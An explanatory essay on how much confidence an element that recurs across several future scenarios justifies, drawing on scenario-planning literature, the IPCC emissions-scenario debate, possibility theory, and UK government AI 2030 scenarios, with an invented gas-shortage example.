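# Recurring elements across scenarios and the confidence they justify

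## What scenarios, forecasts and recurring elements are

A scenario is a coherent account of how some part of the future could unfold, not a prediction that it will. Governments, companies and research bodies write scenarios about energy, climate, war and technology, usually several at a time, to prepare for conditions they cannot predict. Sometimes every scenario in a group contains the same event, and readers tend to believe in that event more as a result. Whether they should depends on how the scenarios were written and on what "believing in the event" means, which is not obvious.

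### Scenarios and forecasts

Scholars of scenario planning have long complained that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, repeated an earlier verdict of "methodological chaos". Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, tested this complaint by searching a library of scenario literature for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages, kept 77 definitions and counted the words in them, which produced a fairly stable definition. A scenario is a possible and plausible story or description of the future and the outside forces that its users do not control, and it belongs to a set whose members differ from one another in some way that matters. This definition is good enough to work with, although a shared vocabulary is weaker evidence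 of agreement than a shared meaning, and most of the texts came from one school of practice.

*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) uses a slightly broader definition, in which a scenario may describe an end state (what the country looks like in 2040), the chain of events that leads there, or both.

A scenario set is a group of scenarios that a reader considers together, whether they come from one project or several. A recurring element is an event, condition or causal pattern that appears in most or all of the scenarios in the set.

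Unlike a scenario, a forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable something is, and anyone can later score it against events. In *Scenarios*, an article on his years as a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, Wack (1985) gives the example of five prominent forecasters whose median forecast in the summer of 1981 was that US national product would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It fell by 1.8%. A scenario of steady growth in 1982 would not have been wrong in the same sense as that forecast, because it would have claimed only that steady growth could happen. In its 2014 glossary, which the Openmod Initiative reproduces for energy modellers, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

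One event is not enough to judge a probability forecast. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have judged well. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, over many forecasts. If she gives 70% to each of 200 events and is well calibrated, about 140 of them will happen. If only 100 do, she was overconfident, because the events happened 50% of the time. Agreement among forecasters doesn't show that they are well calibrated. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, advises against treating surveys of AI experts as calibrated predictions, because all the estimates could be flawed in the same way.

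Scenario writers mostly aim for plausibility rather than probability. They judge whether a scenario could happen given what is known, without attaching a number. Spaniol and Rowland quote the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden as saying that scenarios come from causal rather than probabilistic thinking. A writer asks what would lead to what, and stops when the chain holds together. Plausibility also depends on what the audience finds easy to believe. Hudson Institute's *The use of scenarios* calls plausibility "a great virtue in a scenario" but warns writers against keeping to the most plausible or probable situations, since history often takes turns that most observers would have found implausible.

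Some scenario methods assign probabilities. In cross-impact analysis, which Bishop and colleagues describe, experts estimate how one event would change the probability of another, and a computer runs the combinations many times. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) reviews a long argument among practitioners over whether to assign probabilities. The share of scenarios that contain an element is not its probability, because nobody drew the scenarios at random from the futures that could occur. An element found in all five scenarios of a set therefore does not have a 100% probability simply because it appears in every one.

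### How teams write scenarios

Millett traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, in the 1950s. Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some far worse than others. The word "scenario" came from the film business. Spaniol and Rowland relay one account in which the humorist Leo Rosten proposed it and Kahn liked its emphasis on making a story rather than a forecast. Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French company knew Kahn's approach and tried it on their own market. Shell began experimenting with scenario planning in 1971, and by 1973 recommended it throughout the group in place of a six-year planning system built on forecasts.

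The most common method today is named after the Global Business Network, a consultancy, and spread through a 1991 book by Peter Schwartz. A team starts from a question or a decision and lists the driving forces that affect it, such as prices, laws, technologies and customers' habits. It then ranks the forces by importance and uncertainty. According to FoAM's practical guide, *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, the team selects one to three axes for the scenarios, usually two, from the top of the ranking. Each axis has two opposite ends, so two axes give four combinations. The team writes a story for each combination and works through what it would mean for the decision.

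Shell's French planners built an early matrix of this kind, with the availability of natural gas (large or small) on one axis and French oil policy (liberalised or unchanged) on the other. Larger versions of the method exist, but the number of combinations grows fast. Five uncertainties with three outcomes each give 243 combinations, so a team has to discard nearly all of them before it starts writing.

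In a scenario matrix, each end of an axis appears in exactly half of the stories by design. Small gas availability belonged to two of the four French scenarios and could not have belonged to all four. An element that appears in all four must therefore have another origin. The team may have held an assumption constant while it varied the axes, as Shell's planners did in a later set of four oil scenarios, all of which had producer governments raising their tax take in 1975. Or the team may have worked through each combination separately and reached the same consequence every time. Assumptions and consequences can look the same in the published scenarios. Some methods explicitly include constant assumptions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* has managers identify basic trends alongside the uncertainties, and a trend that the team regards as settled will naturally go into every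 story.

### An example: five scenarios and one gas shortage

In an invented example, five scenarios describe one country's electricity supply in 2040. All five include a gas shortage, loosely defined as power stations needing more gas than they can get.

| Scenario | What sets it apart | How gas runs short |
|---|---|---|
| Fast renewables | Wind and solar supply most electricity | Import terminals close for lack of custom, and a windless winter week finds too few of them open |
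| Late reactors | New nuclear plants open years behind schedule | Gas-fired stations run far more than planned and exhaust the import contracts |
| Trade conflict | The country falls out with its main foreign supplier | The supplier cuts deliveries |
| Rapid electrification | Cars and heating switch to electricity quickly | Demand rises faster than new gas supply |
| Weak economy | Investment stalls | Nobody pays for new terminals and storage |

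Suppose that one team at the energy ministry wrote all five scenarios. The team tried to make them differ, since a set is meant to offer contrast, but included a gas shortage in every one. The five appearances reflect one judgment about gas, so writing ten scenarios the same way would have repeated the shortage without adding evidence. How much confidence the recurrence justifies depends on why the team kept the shortage in. Its members may have tried hard to write a believable future without one and failed, which would be a reason to take the shortage seriously. They may never have considered varying the gas supply. Or the minister may have asked for scenarios of supply crises, in which case the shortage was part of the brief.

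Now suppose that the ministry, the grid operator, a university, an oil company and an environmental group each published one of the five scenarios. The five teams decided separately whether to include a shortage, and none was trying to make its story differ from the others. Their agreement can count as evidence in a way that agreement among the ministry's own scenarios cannot. It may still be weak evidence, because all five teams may have relied on the same published outlook for gas imports. The agreement may also result partly from how the reader chose the reports, since someone who searched for studies of energy crises will have found crises.

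### Four meanings of confidence

An energy minister who has read the five scenarios might say she now has more confidence in the shortage. She could mean any of four things.

She may mean that the shortage is probable. This is a forecast, even if she gives no number, and it needs evidence about how likely the futures with a shortage are compared with those without one.

She may mean only that the shortage is possible, in the sense that nothing known rules it out. One coherent scenario with sound assumptions is enough to show that. The other four are useful because they describe other ways gas could run short, but they do not make the shortage any more possible.

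She may mean that she understands which events would lead to a shortage and which would prevent one. How well someone understands an event doesn't determine how likely it is. Engineers know in detail how dams fail, for example, but dams rarely fail. And a long record of shortages in one winter out of three would justify fairly confident odds for next winter, even for someone who has no idea why shortages happen.

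Finally, she may mean that the shortage deserves preparation, which depends on how likely it is, how much harm it would do and what can be done about it. If a shortage would cost the country 2 billion and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is 100 million, so storage that reliably prevents it for 30 million is worth buying even though the shortage probably won't happen. A probable shortage might deserve little preparation if it would be mild or if nothing affordable would help.

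People easily confuse these meanings in conversation. "We should plan for a gas shortage" becomes "a gas shortage is coming" within a meeting or two, although the only argument for the plan may have been the harm a shortage would do if no one had prepared.

### Three routes from recurrence to confidence

An element's recurrence is a fact about a set of texts, so the minister needs a further premise to conclude anything from it about the country's gas in 2040. Three such premises are available.

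One reason a recurring element can justify confidence is that the scenarios cover nearly all the possibilities. If the five scenarios together represent nearly everything that could happen to the electricity supply by 2040, and a shortage occurs in every future they represent, then a shortage is very probable. This works like a proof by cases in mathematics, so it doesn't matter who wrote the scenarios or whether they talked to each other. The argument fails if the set leaves out a fairly likely future in which gas stays plentiful, such as one where demand falls and the terminals stay open. It also isn't enough for each scenario to describe a shortage, because a heading like "Fast renewables" may cover many futures, and most of them may have no shortage.

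Another premise is that the scenarios agree independently, like witnesses who saw the same accident from different windows. If five teams studied the gas market separately and each judged a shortage likely enough to write about, their agreement might be more convincing than one team's judgment, even if their scenarios did not cover large parts of what could happen. This reasoning holds only if the teams did not copy from each other or from a common source, and would probably have written something else had a shortage been very unlikely. It therefore does not apply to a set of scenarios written by one team.

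The remaining premise is that one cause operates in all the scenarios. Suppose the country's own gas field will be nearly empty by 2035, whatever happens to reactors, trade or the economy. Then the country depends on imports in every scenario in the table, and the shortage recurs because of that dependence. If so, the minister has learned something about futures that nobody wrote down, because the field will be nearly empty in those too. She has also learned why a shortage threatens, which she could not have learned from coverage or from agreement among witnesses. But a nearly empty field causes a shortage only if imports fail to fill the gap, and they fail for a different reason in each of the five scenarios. Her confidence in a shortage can therefore be no stronger than her grounds for expecting imports to fall short in the unwritten futures too.

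## Whether scenarios give understanding rather than calibrated predictions

Many scenario planners would tell the minister not to look for odds in her five scenarios. They think nobody can give calibrated probabilities for a country's gas supply in 2040, and that scenarios are valuable because they offer the best current understanding of what could happen. If no single scenario is a prediction, it seems to follow that an element recurring in several of them isn't one either. Some premises of this argument are much better than others.

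### The argument

Nobody can judge calibration from a handful of forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20 events a 70% chance each, the number that happen could range from about 10 to 18 by chance alone. That makes it hard to distinguish her from someone whose 70% forecasts come true only 55% of the time. With 200 forecasts, the range is about 127 to 153, which is proportionally much narrower. The questions also have to be similar, since a good record on tomorrow's rain is little evidence of good judgment about wars.

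Long-range questions rarely come in the numbers needed to check calibration. A forecast about 2040 can't be checked until then. Asking 200 questions about that year helps only partly, because a single war or invention could decide dozens of them. Some questions also concern events without precedent. So nobody can show that a probability for such an event is calibrated. The untested probability may still be useful, because a forecaster with a good record on one-year questions may keep some of that skill over fifteen years.

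The next premise is that a detailed scenario would make a bad forecast. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is about 11% (0.8^10). With twenty such steps, it is about 1%. Adding detail cannot make a story more probable, although it often makes the story more convincing.

On this argument, writing a scenario is still worthwhile because the team has to state what causes what. If they write "the import terminals close", they must work out who would close them, how much business the terminals would have to lose first, and why the government would let it happen. If nobody on the team can answer, they have found a gap in their knowledge that an estimate such as "30% chance of a shortage" would have hidden. The scenarios then contain the team's best current understanding of what could happen.

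That conclusion goes further than the premises. Writing out a causal belief makes it easier to criticise but does not make it true. "Best" also implies a comparison with other methods, and the premises contain none.

### Katzke's case for AI strategy

In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke applies much of this argument to catastrophic risks from AI. Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event among similar past cases. Katzke points out that humanity's transition to a world with transformative AI has no similar past cases, so forecasters have no base rate for how often such transitions go well.

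He also argues that existing forecasts are poor. In a large survey of AI experts, Grace and colleagues found that the answers differed too widely for many of them to be close to the truth, and that they shifted with the wording of the questions. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of a different set of AI questions, was more favourable. Katzke reports a Brier score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute brought experts together with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and gave them incentives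 to persuade one another. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about the risk from AI.

Katzke concludes that AI strategists should use scenarios to complement forecasting, partly to find out which questions are worth forecasting. He also concedes that few strategies will work in every scenario. If a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, the strategist has to judge which scenarios are more likely, so she still needs the probabilities that scenarios were supposed to let her do without.

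Katzke is also wary of scenarios that researchers build from expert opinion. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 variables that could shape the future of AI, such as its speed of development and the state of international governance. The variables had a total of 47 possible values, which gave over 15 million combinations. The researchers surveyed experts on each variable and used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the answers. Katzke thinks these scenarios have predictive value only if the experts' forecasts do.

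A commenter on the essay objected that experts may disagree about when advanced AI will arrive but agree about how one variable depends on another. Scenarios built on those dependencies could then be more accurate than the experts' own forecasts. The commenter compared writing a scenario to forming a coherent hypothesis, whose probability someone can judge later. Katzke accepted the principle but pointed out that 14 variables form 91 pairs, and he knew of no data showing that experts agree about so many dependencies. The wording of the questions might also distort experts' answers about dependencies, as it distorted their forecasts. So a scenario gives understanding if its claims about how variables depend on each other are true, and people can investigate those claims without waiting for the whole story to happen.

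### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Critics of the argument reply that scenario writers judge probabilities whether they admit it or not. A team that rejects a story as far-fetched has judged it improbable, and a reader who must act on the remaining stories will judge for herself how likely each one is. Climate scientists argued publicly about this in 2001.

The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Six modelling teams had produced 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century, which the report described as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The IPCC argued, much as above, that scenarios help people assess systems that are unpredictable or poorly understood, and that some of the uncertainty comes from omissions that nobody can quantify. But it also excluded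 what it called outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios. "Outlying" may only have meant far from the other scenarios in the literature, but in practice the exclusion implied that readers could ignore those futures.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature*. According to IPCC (2007), which later summarised both sides, he wanted experts to assign the probabilities because decision-makers would otherwise assign their own without the established techniques for controlling bias. In *The worst-case scenario*, Schneider recalls briefing a US senator with a colleague in 1988 on the risk of surprises from rapid climate change, though the details were unclear. A politician hearing this needs to know how likely a surprise is as well as how bad it would be.

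Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the emissions report, refused to assign probabilities. According to the IPCC's summary, their side argued that climate change involves deep uncertainty, in which the models, the values that go into them and the interactions between their parts are unknown or contested. Probabilities elicited from experts might therefore misrepresent how much anyone knows.

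Schneider was right that users would supply the missing numbers. In July 2001, climate researchers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming assumed that 35 of the scenarios were equally likely, since the report gave no weights. But "equally valid" does not mean equally likely, and the probabilities that equal weighting produces depend on how the scenarios are divided. The report sorted its scenarios into four families, and also into six groups, three of which belonged to a single family, A1. A1 has a probability of 25% if each family gets the same weight and 50% if each group does.

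Lempert, Nakicenovic and two colleagues argue against consensus probabilities at greater length in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They define deep uncertainty as a condition in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to value the results. They warn that people tend to find an expert's probabilities credible when the numbers suit their own values and policies, and to mistake any probability distribution for a true measure of likelihood simply because it consists of numbers.

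Their alternative starts from a policy. Analysts simulate it in thousands of cases and sort the cases by whether the policy did well or badly. They then ask what the bad cases have in common, whether some cheap measure would protect against them, and how likely they would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. For the minister, storage at 30 million is worth buying if the chance of losing 2 billion exceeds 1.5%, so she doesn't have to decide whether that chance is 4% or 10%.

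She still has to judge whether the probability is above 1.5%, though this is an easier probability judgment. Lempert and colleagues accept that such judgments are needed, since their method ends with a few probabilities for the remaining risks. They also consider ordinary probability forecasts more useful where science can set firm bounds on the problem.

Schneider's side is therefore right that judging a scenario plausible involves judging its probability. But people can make a rough judgment without being able to make a finer one. Someone can be sure that a stranger is between 20 and 60 without knowing whether 35 is more likely than 45. Scenario writers can reasonably refuse to rank their stories by probability, provided they tell readers what they excluded and why.

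### Comparing scenarios with other methods

Katzke's evidence shows that forecasting AI is hard, but not that scenarios do any better. The forecasters' Brier score of 0.207 is poor, but it beats the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question, so they knew something. No comparable score exists for scenarios without probabilities, so their writers could know less than the forecasters without anyone noticing. Calling scenarios the best understanding available requires comparing them with at least trend extrapolation, base rates and forecasting tournaments.

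In the comments on Katzke's essay, one reader proposed such a comparison. The reader suggested extrapolating spending on computing, the price and performance of hardware, and scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as developers train it with more computing power and data. The reader thought this a stronger baseline than the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had achieved, and quoted a participant who had noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. If the participant was right, the disagreement between experts and superforecasters is better evidence about who took part than about the limits of forecasting. The reader admitted, though, that it is hard to infer from these trends which tasks AI systems will be able to do.

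Base rates are also more widely available than Katzke's argument suggests. Many of the steps in a scenario about transformative AI have precedents, even though the transition as a whole does not. Governments have nationalised industries, companies have lost secrets to spies, rival states have signed arms treaties and gas suppliers have cut off deliveries. A writer can check how often each has happened before making a scenario depend on it.

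A defender of scenarios can reply that they are meant to give understanding rather than calibrated predictions. A trend line for gas demand gives a figure for 2040 if present tendencies continue, but no account of what might interrupt them. Someone who understands the gas market can say what would follow if the terminals closed, or if the main supplier broke its contracts. The distinction is fair, and the two methods can be combined, since a scenario writer can start from a trend and ask what would break it.

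But the comparison is still possible, because people can be better or worse at answering such questions. Researchers could have some planners write scenarios and give others a report on trends and base rates, then ask both groups what would follow from various events. They could later check whose answers were more accurate for the events that happened. If the planners who wrote scenarios did better, that would support calling scenarios "best". Without such results, the argument shows only that scenarios can improve understanding, which is a good reason to write them but not to prefer them to all other methods.

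### Correcting claims that nobody can score

When a forecaster is repeatedly overconfident, her record shows it. But a scenario in which gas could run short is consistent with either a shortage or no shortage in 2040, so its writers wouldn't learn from either outcome that they were wrong. A team could hold a mistaken belief about gas markets for decades and write it into every new set of scenarios. Readers would then see the same element recur because nobody had corrected the mistake.

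However, people can also correct scenarios before the outcomes are known. Years before 2040, a geologist may discover that the country's gas field holds twice as much gas as the scenarios assume. Scenarios also contain causal claims, such as that terminals close when they lose a third of their customers, which economists can check against terminals in other countries or in the past. Readers can check a scenario more directly when it includes dates, as they have with AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI development.

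Critics can therefore correct many parts of a scenario, if its writers have stated them clearly enough to be wrong. For example, they can check whether "terminals close when they lose a third of their customers", but "the market deteriorates" is too vague to check. These checks don't test the choice of scenarios, however. Every causal claim in the minister's five scenarios could be correct even if the team had overlooked the most likely future.

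### Possibilism

Some philosophers of climate science defend the refusal to give probabilities as a general position, which they call possibilism. A climate model is a computer simulation that calculates how the climate would respond to an emissions scenario. Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav argue that a model's result usually shows that an outcome is possible but not how probable it is.

The main reason, according to Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, is that nobody can tell how far a model's successes extend. Suppose a model reproduces twentieth-century temperatures. To judge whether this makes its predictions about ocean currents reliable, scientists need to know quantitatively how the two are connected, and they mostly depend on the models themselves for that knowledge.

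His example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse in this century only if scientists added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this defect affected the models' predictions. If the models all predicted that the circulation would survive, they might agree only because they shared the defect.

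Katzav objects to the way IPCC reports have treated agreement among models as rough guidance to how likely an outcome is. Each modelling centre tries to build the best model it can, and nobody assigns the centres different parts of the range of uncertainty to explore, so many of their assumptions are the same.

He proposes possibility theory as an alternative. It gives each outcome a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible). Probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up, but possibilities do not. The possibility that either A or B happens is the larger of the two:

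Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

If a shortage caused by a trade conflict is fully possible, then a shortage has a possibility of 1. The possibility stays at 1 if a shortage caused by a lack of investment is also fully possible. Likewise, if one climate model has already shown that a prediction is fully possible, agreement from nine other models does not make it more possible.

The theory also has a measure of necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite:

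N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Under this formula, a shortage that appears in all five scenarios has a necessity of 0 as long as a single future without a shortage is fully possible, even if nobody has written it down. The minister can raise the necessity only by finding reasons to doubt the futures without a shortage, not by collecting more scenarios with one.

Possibility theory loses some information that probabilities provide. If two mutually exclusive causes of a shortage each have a 10% chance, there is a 20% chance that one of them occurs, and a minister deciding on storage would want to know that. In possibility theory, both 10% and 20% may correspond to "fully possible".

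Katzav's case is stronger for events about which very little is known. Scientists can reasonably assign a low probability to a supervolcano eruption this century because they know such eruptions are rare. But the evidence that the rapid collapse of Antarctic ice cliffs can add substantially to sea levels by 2100 is limited and conflicting. Giving the collapse a low probability too would make the two events look alike and hide how little scientists know about the ice. Katzav would call the collapse partially possible, with a value between 0 and 1.

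In *Against "Possibilist" Interpretations of Climate Models*, Dethier (2023) accepts that some model results may show only a possibility, but denies that this is true in general. Every scientific model simplifies. Astronomers can treat planets as points, which gets their density very wrong, and still calculate their speeds. Climate models from as early as the 1970s have predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well, so scientists should use their results when judging how probable different amounts of warming are.

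Dethier's next argument concerns the warming that has already happened. To find out how much of it humans caused, scientists fit an equation to the observed temperatures, which in simplified form is

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + υ

Here Y is the observed change, each X is the pattern of warming that one cause should produce, each β is the share due to that cause, and υ is the natural variability of the climate. If the β for greenhouse gases is 0.95, they caused 95% of the warming. But the patterns usually come from climate models. If models show only what is possible, these studies can show only that humans may have contributed to the warming, which is far weaker than what climate scientists conclude from them.

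He also argues that possibilism handles extremes badly. Even if models were random draws from the right distribution, it would take 14 of them to have an even chance of including an outcome in the most extreme 5% (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). With five draws, the same as the minister's number of scenarios, the chance is only 23%. Someone who considers only the models' outcomes will therefore probably miss the extremes. A probability distribution covers them at least roughly, and scientists can widen it when they learn that their models cluster too closely.

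Katzav replies that Dethier has misread him. He objects that no one can say what the models' successes imply for their uncertain predictions, not that the models simplify. Dethier's remedy for the extremes also assumes that the real climate behaves like one more draw from the same population as the models. That assumption fails if all the models share a defect, as with the Atlantic circulation.

Dethier's general argument is stronger than Katzav's, because models with a long record of accurate predictions do provide evidence about probability. But his best examples depend on such a record, and most scenarios about society have no comparable one. For example, nobody has spent fifty years testing how well scenarios of trade conflict predict gas supplies. Katzav's caution is therefore usually the more sensible starting point for scenarios like the minister's, although particular elements may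 have a much better record than the scenarios as a whole.

### Predicting from what scenarios share

Scenario writers often state that none of their stories is a prediction. They usually don't say they are sure of the events that every story shares, though a reader may assume they are and take the disclaimer to apply only to the differences. The IPCC, for example, assigned no probability to any of its 40 emissions scenarios, so a reader who calls their common features probable needs separate reasons for doing so.

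An element shared by several scenarios can be probable even when each scenario is improbable. If five people each write down a possible sequence of ten coin tosses, each sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring. All five sequences might contain at least one head, which has a 99.9% chance of happening in ten real tosses. All five might also begin with a head, which has a 50% chance. Both features appear in every sequence, so a reader has to know how coins behave to tell which one is nearly certain.

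The minister's position is harder than in the coin example because she knows less about gas markets than we know about coins. Suppose each of her five detailed scenarios has a 1% chance of happening, and no two can happen together. All five include a shortage, so the probability of a shortage is at least 5%. It could be as high as 100%, depending on how likely a shortage is in the remaining 95% of cases.

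## Defining the recurring element and checking what the scenarios cover

A range from 5% to 100% doesn't help the minister. To narrow it, she needs to know exactly what her five scenarios have in common and how much of the future they leave out.

### Wording the element

The five scenarios share a gas shortage partly because the term is defined so loosely. Suppose the full texts give these details. With fast renewables, the stations run short for one windless week in 2039. In the weak economy, they run short for a few days each winter from 2036. Late reactors and rapid electrification both cause shortages that last for months, starting in 2036 or later. The government rations gas only in the trade conflict, in 2032. All five scenarios would then count if the definition covered any shortage, but only one would if it required rationing.

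| Wording | Scenarios that contain it |
|---|---|
| The country has energy trouble | 5 |
| Power stations get less gas than they need at some time before the end of 2040 | 5 |
| Power stations get less gas than they need for at least 30 days in one year | 3 |
| The government rations gas before 2035 | 1 |

A vaguely worded element recurs in more scenarios because more kinds of event satisfy it. Vague wording also makes the claim more probable, since every future with gas rationing before 2035 is also a future with energy trouble. But a claim can become so vague that it is nearly certain and no longer useful. The last fifteen years probably contained energy trouble too, such as a price spike or a strike at a terminal. If an element would appear in any honest history of the recent past, the minister learns little from finding it in five scenarios of the future.

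The definition of a recurring element should specify the event, place, size and date precisely enough that two readers working independently mark the same scenarios. They should settle the definition before they count, or they will be tempted to broaden it to include a scenario that doesn't fit. Besides "present" and "absent", they need a "not addressed" label for scenarios that don't mention the element. If a scenario about trade never mentions gas, that doesn't mean gas stays plentiful in it, because its writer may not have thought about gas at all.

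High agreement between the readers is less impressive when the element is common. If each reader marks 90% of the scenarios as containing it, and both do so at random, they will still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such readers who agree on 90% of the scenarios get a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. With five scenarios, kappa would mean very little, and the readers would do better to discuss each scenario they disagree on.

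### Sorting scenarios into types

Wording matters even more when someone compares scenarios from many projects. Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues did this in *Scenario Archetypes* (2012), for a British research project on whether today's sustainability measures for cities would still work in 40 years. They found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and, by reading the narratives, matched over 150 of them to six types that the Global Scenario Group, an international team, had first proposed in 1997.

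| Kind of world | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Market Forces | Free trade, deregulation and growth set the course |
| Conventional | Policy Reform | Governments enforce environmental and social goals, but people's habits barely change |
| Great Transitions | New Sustainability Paradigm | People's values change and a cooperative global society develops |
| Great Transitions | Eco-Communalism | People live in self-reliant local communities |
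| Barbarization | Fortress World | Elites in protected enclaves control an impoverished majority |
| Barbarization | Breakdown | Civil order and institutions collapse |

Hunt and colleagues concluded that researchers could adopt these types instead of writing another set. That is sensible, because the match shows that people who write about the coming decades keep returning to a few stories, and so presumably find them possible.

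Overlap between projects doesn't show that any of the stories is probable. Market Forces and Fortress World describe very different futures, so two projects that each include both agree on a range of outcomes, not on an event. A recurring element would have to appear in all six types, and anything general enough to do so would be nearly as vague as "energy trouble".

Hunt and colleagues also made matches easier to find by starting from the six types and looking for scenarios that resembled them. They don't report how many scenarios fitted none of the types, and some fitted more than one. For example, they list the Technogarden scenario under both Policy Reform and Fortress World. They leave another scenario, Global Orchestration, out of Market Forces in their text but include it in their table. A second reader with the same descriptions might well have sorted the scenarios differently.

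An earlier review of 124 scenarios by Morita and colleagues included 21 stories of high-tech optimism, which match none of the six types. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a separate type for technology may be unnecessary because technology plays a part in all the others. They may be right, but this removes the 21 exceptions only by changing how the stories are classified. Hunt and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the similarities were unavoidable because later writers had used the Group's work or the same driving forces.

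Only three of the scenarios matched Breakdown. Hunt and colleagues think writers may avoid it because nobody likes to consider such a world possible, and because it is hard to test a sustainability measure in a society that has already collapsed. Neither reason concerns how probable a breakdown is, so an element can be rare in scenarios just because people don't want to write about it.

### Elements that the design puts in every scenario

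Once the wording is settled, the minister should set aside the design-fixed elements, which appear in every scenario because of the brief, the rules or the method. Their recurrence is therefore not evidence about the world.

Some of these elements are hard to notice. A team that varies the speed of renewable construction and the state of trade relations may hold the size of the gas field and the planning laws fixed without deciding to, so the published list of assumptions may not mention them. The minister can find them by listing what could change by 2040 and checking which items stay the same in every scenario.

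Other teams publish the rules they used to choose their scenarios. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science developed five scenarios to help officials plan for advances in AI. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that the team left out any new interventions by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios. The team also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts it consulted thought that governments would have to act to control the risks and secure the benefits. All five futures are therefore difficult ones in which the government does nothing new. Because the team assumed this inaction, its recurrence is not evidence that the government will probably fail to act.

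GO-Science calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so none of the five futures is plausible as written. They make more sense as claims about what could happen if the government took no new action. The same would apply to the minister's scenarios if her team had assumed no new measures on gas. If five of them ended in a shortage, she would learn something she needs to know about the consequences of doing nothing, but not how likely a shortage is once she has read them and can act.

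When every scenario follows the same rule, the effects of that rule recur too. If no scenario contains new regulation, any harm that regulation would have prevented can occur in all of them. A reader who sets aside the missing regulation should also not count the harm as an independent finding.

The way a team selects its scenarios can also fix an element. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates the 2023 set, describes how the original team chose its five. The team combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties: the capability of AI systems, access to them, their safety, their use, and geopolitics. It eliminated those of the 32 combinations it judged implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

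Although geopolitics was one of the uncertainties, none of the five scenarios has strong international cooperation. On a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high), they score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for global cooperation. The 2023 team describes it as a "consistent theme" of its scenarios that problems are harder to manage when governments' measures are not global. This may well be true, but the team would have had to write a scenario with strong cooperation to see whether the problems became easier to manage.

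In scenarios that come from computer models, a design-fixed element can be mistaken for a measurement. *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, draws on a large database of emissions scenarios. A number of them use about 100 exajoules of bioenergy (energy from crops, wood and other plant matter). The IPCC attributes this cluster to a limit imposed in many model comparisons, in which several teams run similar assumptions through their own models. The limit appears in the results of every team that adopted it, so the cluster does not show agreement about how much bioenergy the world will use.

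An element set aside may still be true. The country's gas field may be running out, for example, but the evidence for that comes from geologists and would be just as strong if the ministry had written one scenario or none.

### The claim that AI will have a profound impact

In the foreword to *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean, writes that the scenarios "are not predictions", and in the next sentence that it is "clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030". The two statements are compatible, as the coin-toss example showed, but the second is a confident prediction, so it needs its own support.

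The scenarios give little support to the foreword's claim of a profound impact. In one of them, Slow Burn, AI progress slows, few organisations adopt the technology, the economic gains are minimal and job losses are confined to certain sectors. One reader might call this impact profound because some occupations shrink. Another might not, since GO-Science describes the scenario as one in which AI causes less disruption than expected. On the second reading, Slow Burn is a counterexample to the foreword's claim.

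The evidence about the present is better. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that leading systems complete about half the time. GO-Science cites its finding that this length had grown from about 4 minutes to 12 hours by February 2026. ChatGPT had roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 and 800 million by late 2025. McLean also writes that AI has already transformed software development and cybersecurity. This evidence supports her prediction independently of the scenarios.

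How well it supports the prediction again depends on the wording. If "profound impact" means that AI will have transformed some fields by 2030, McLean's own account implies this has already happened. If it means widespread job losses across the economy, the evidence is less direct. GO-Science warns that the figures for software tasks do not imply equal autonomy in other work, and it says only that AI *could* displace significant numbers of workers by 2030.

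### Calculating what the scenarios leave open

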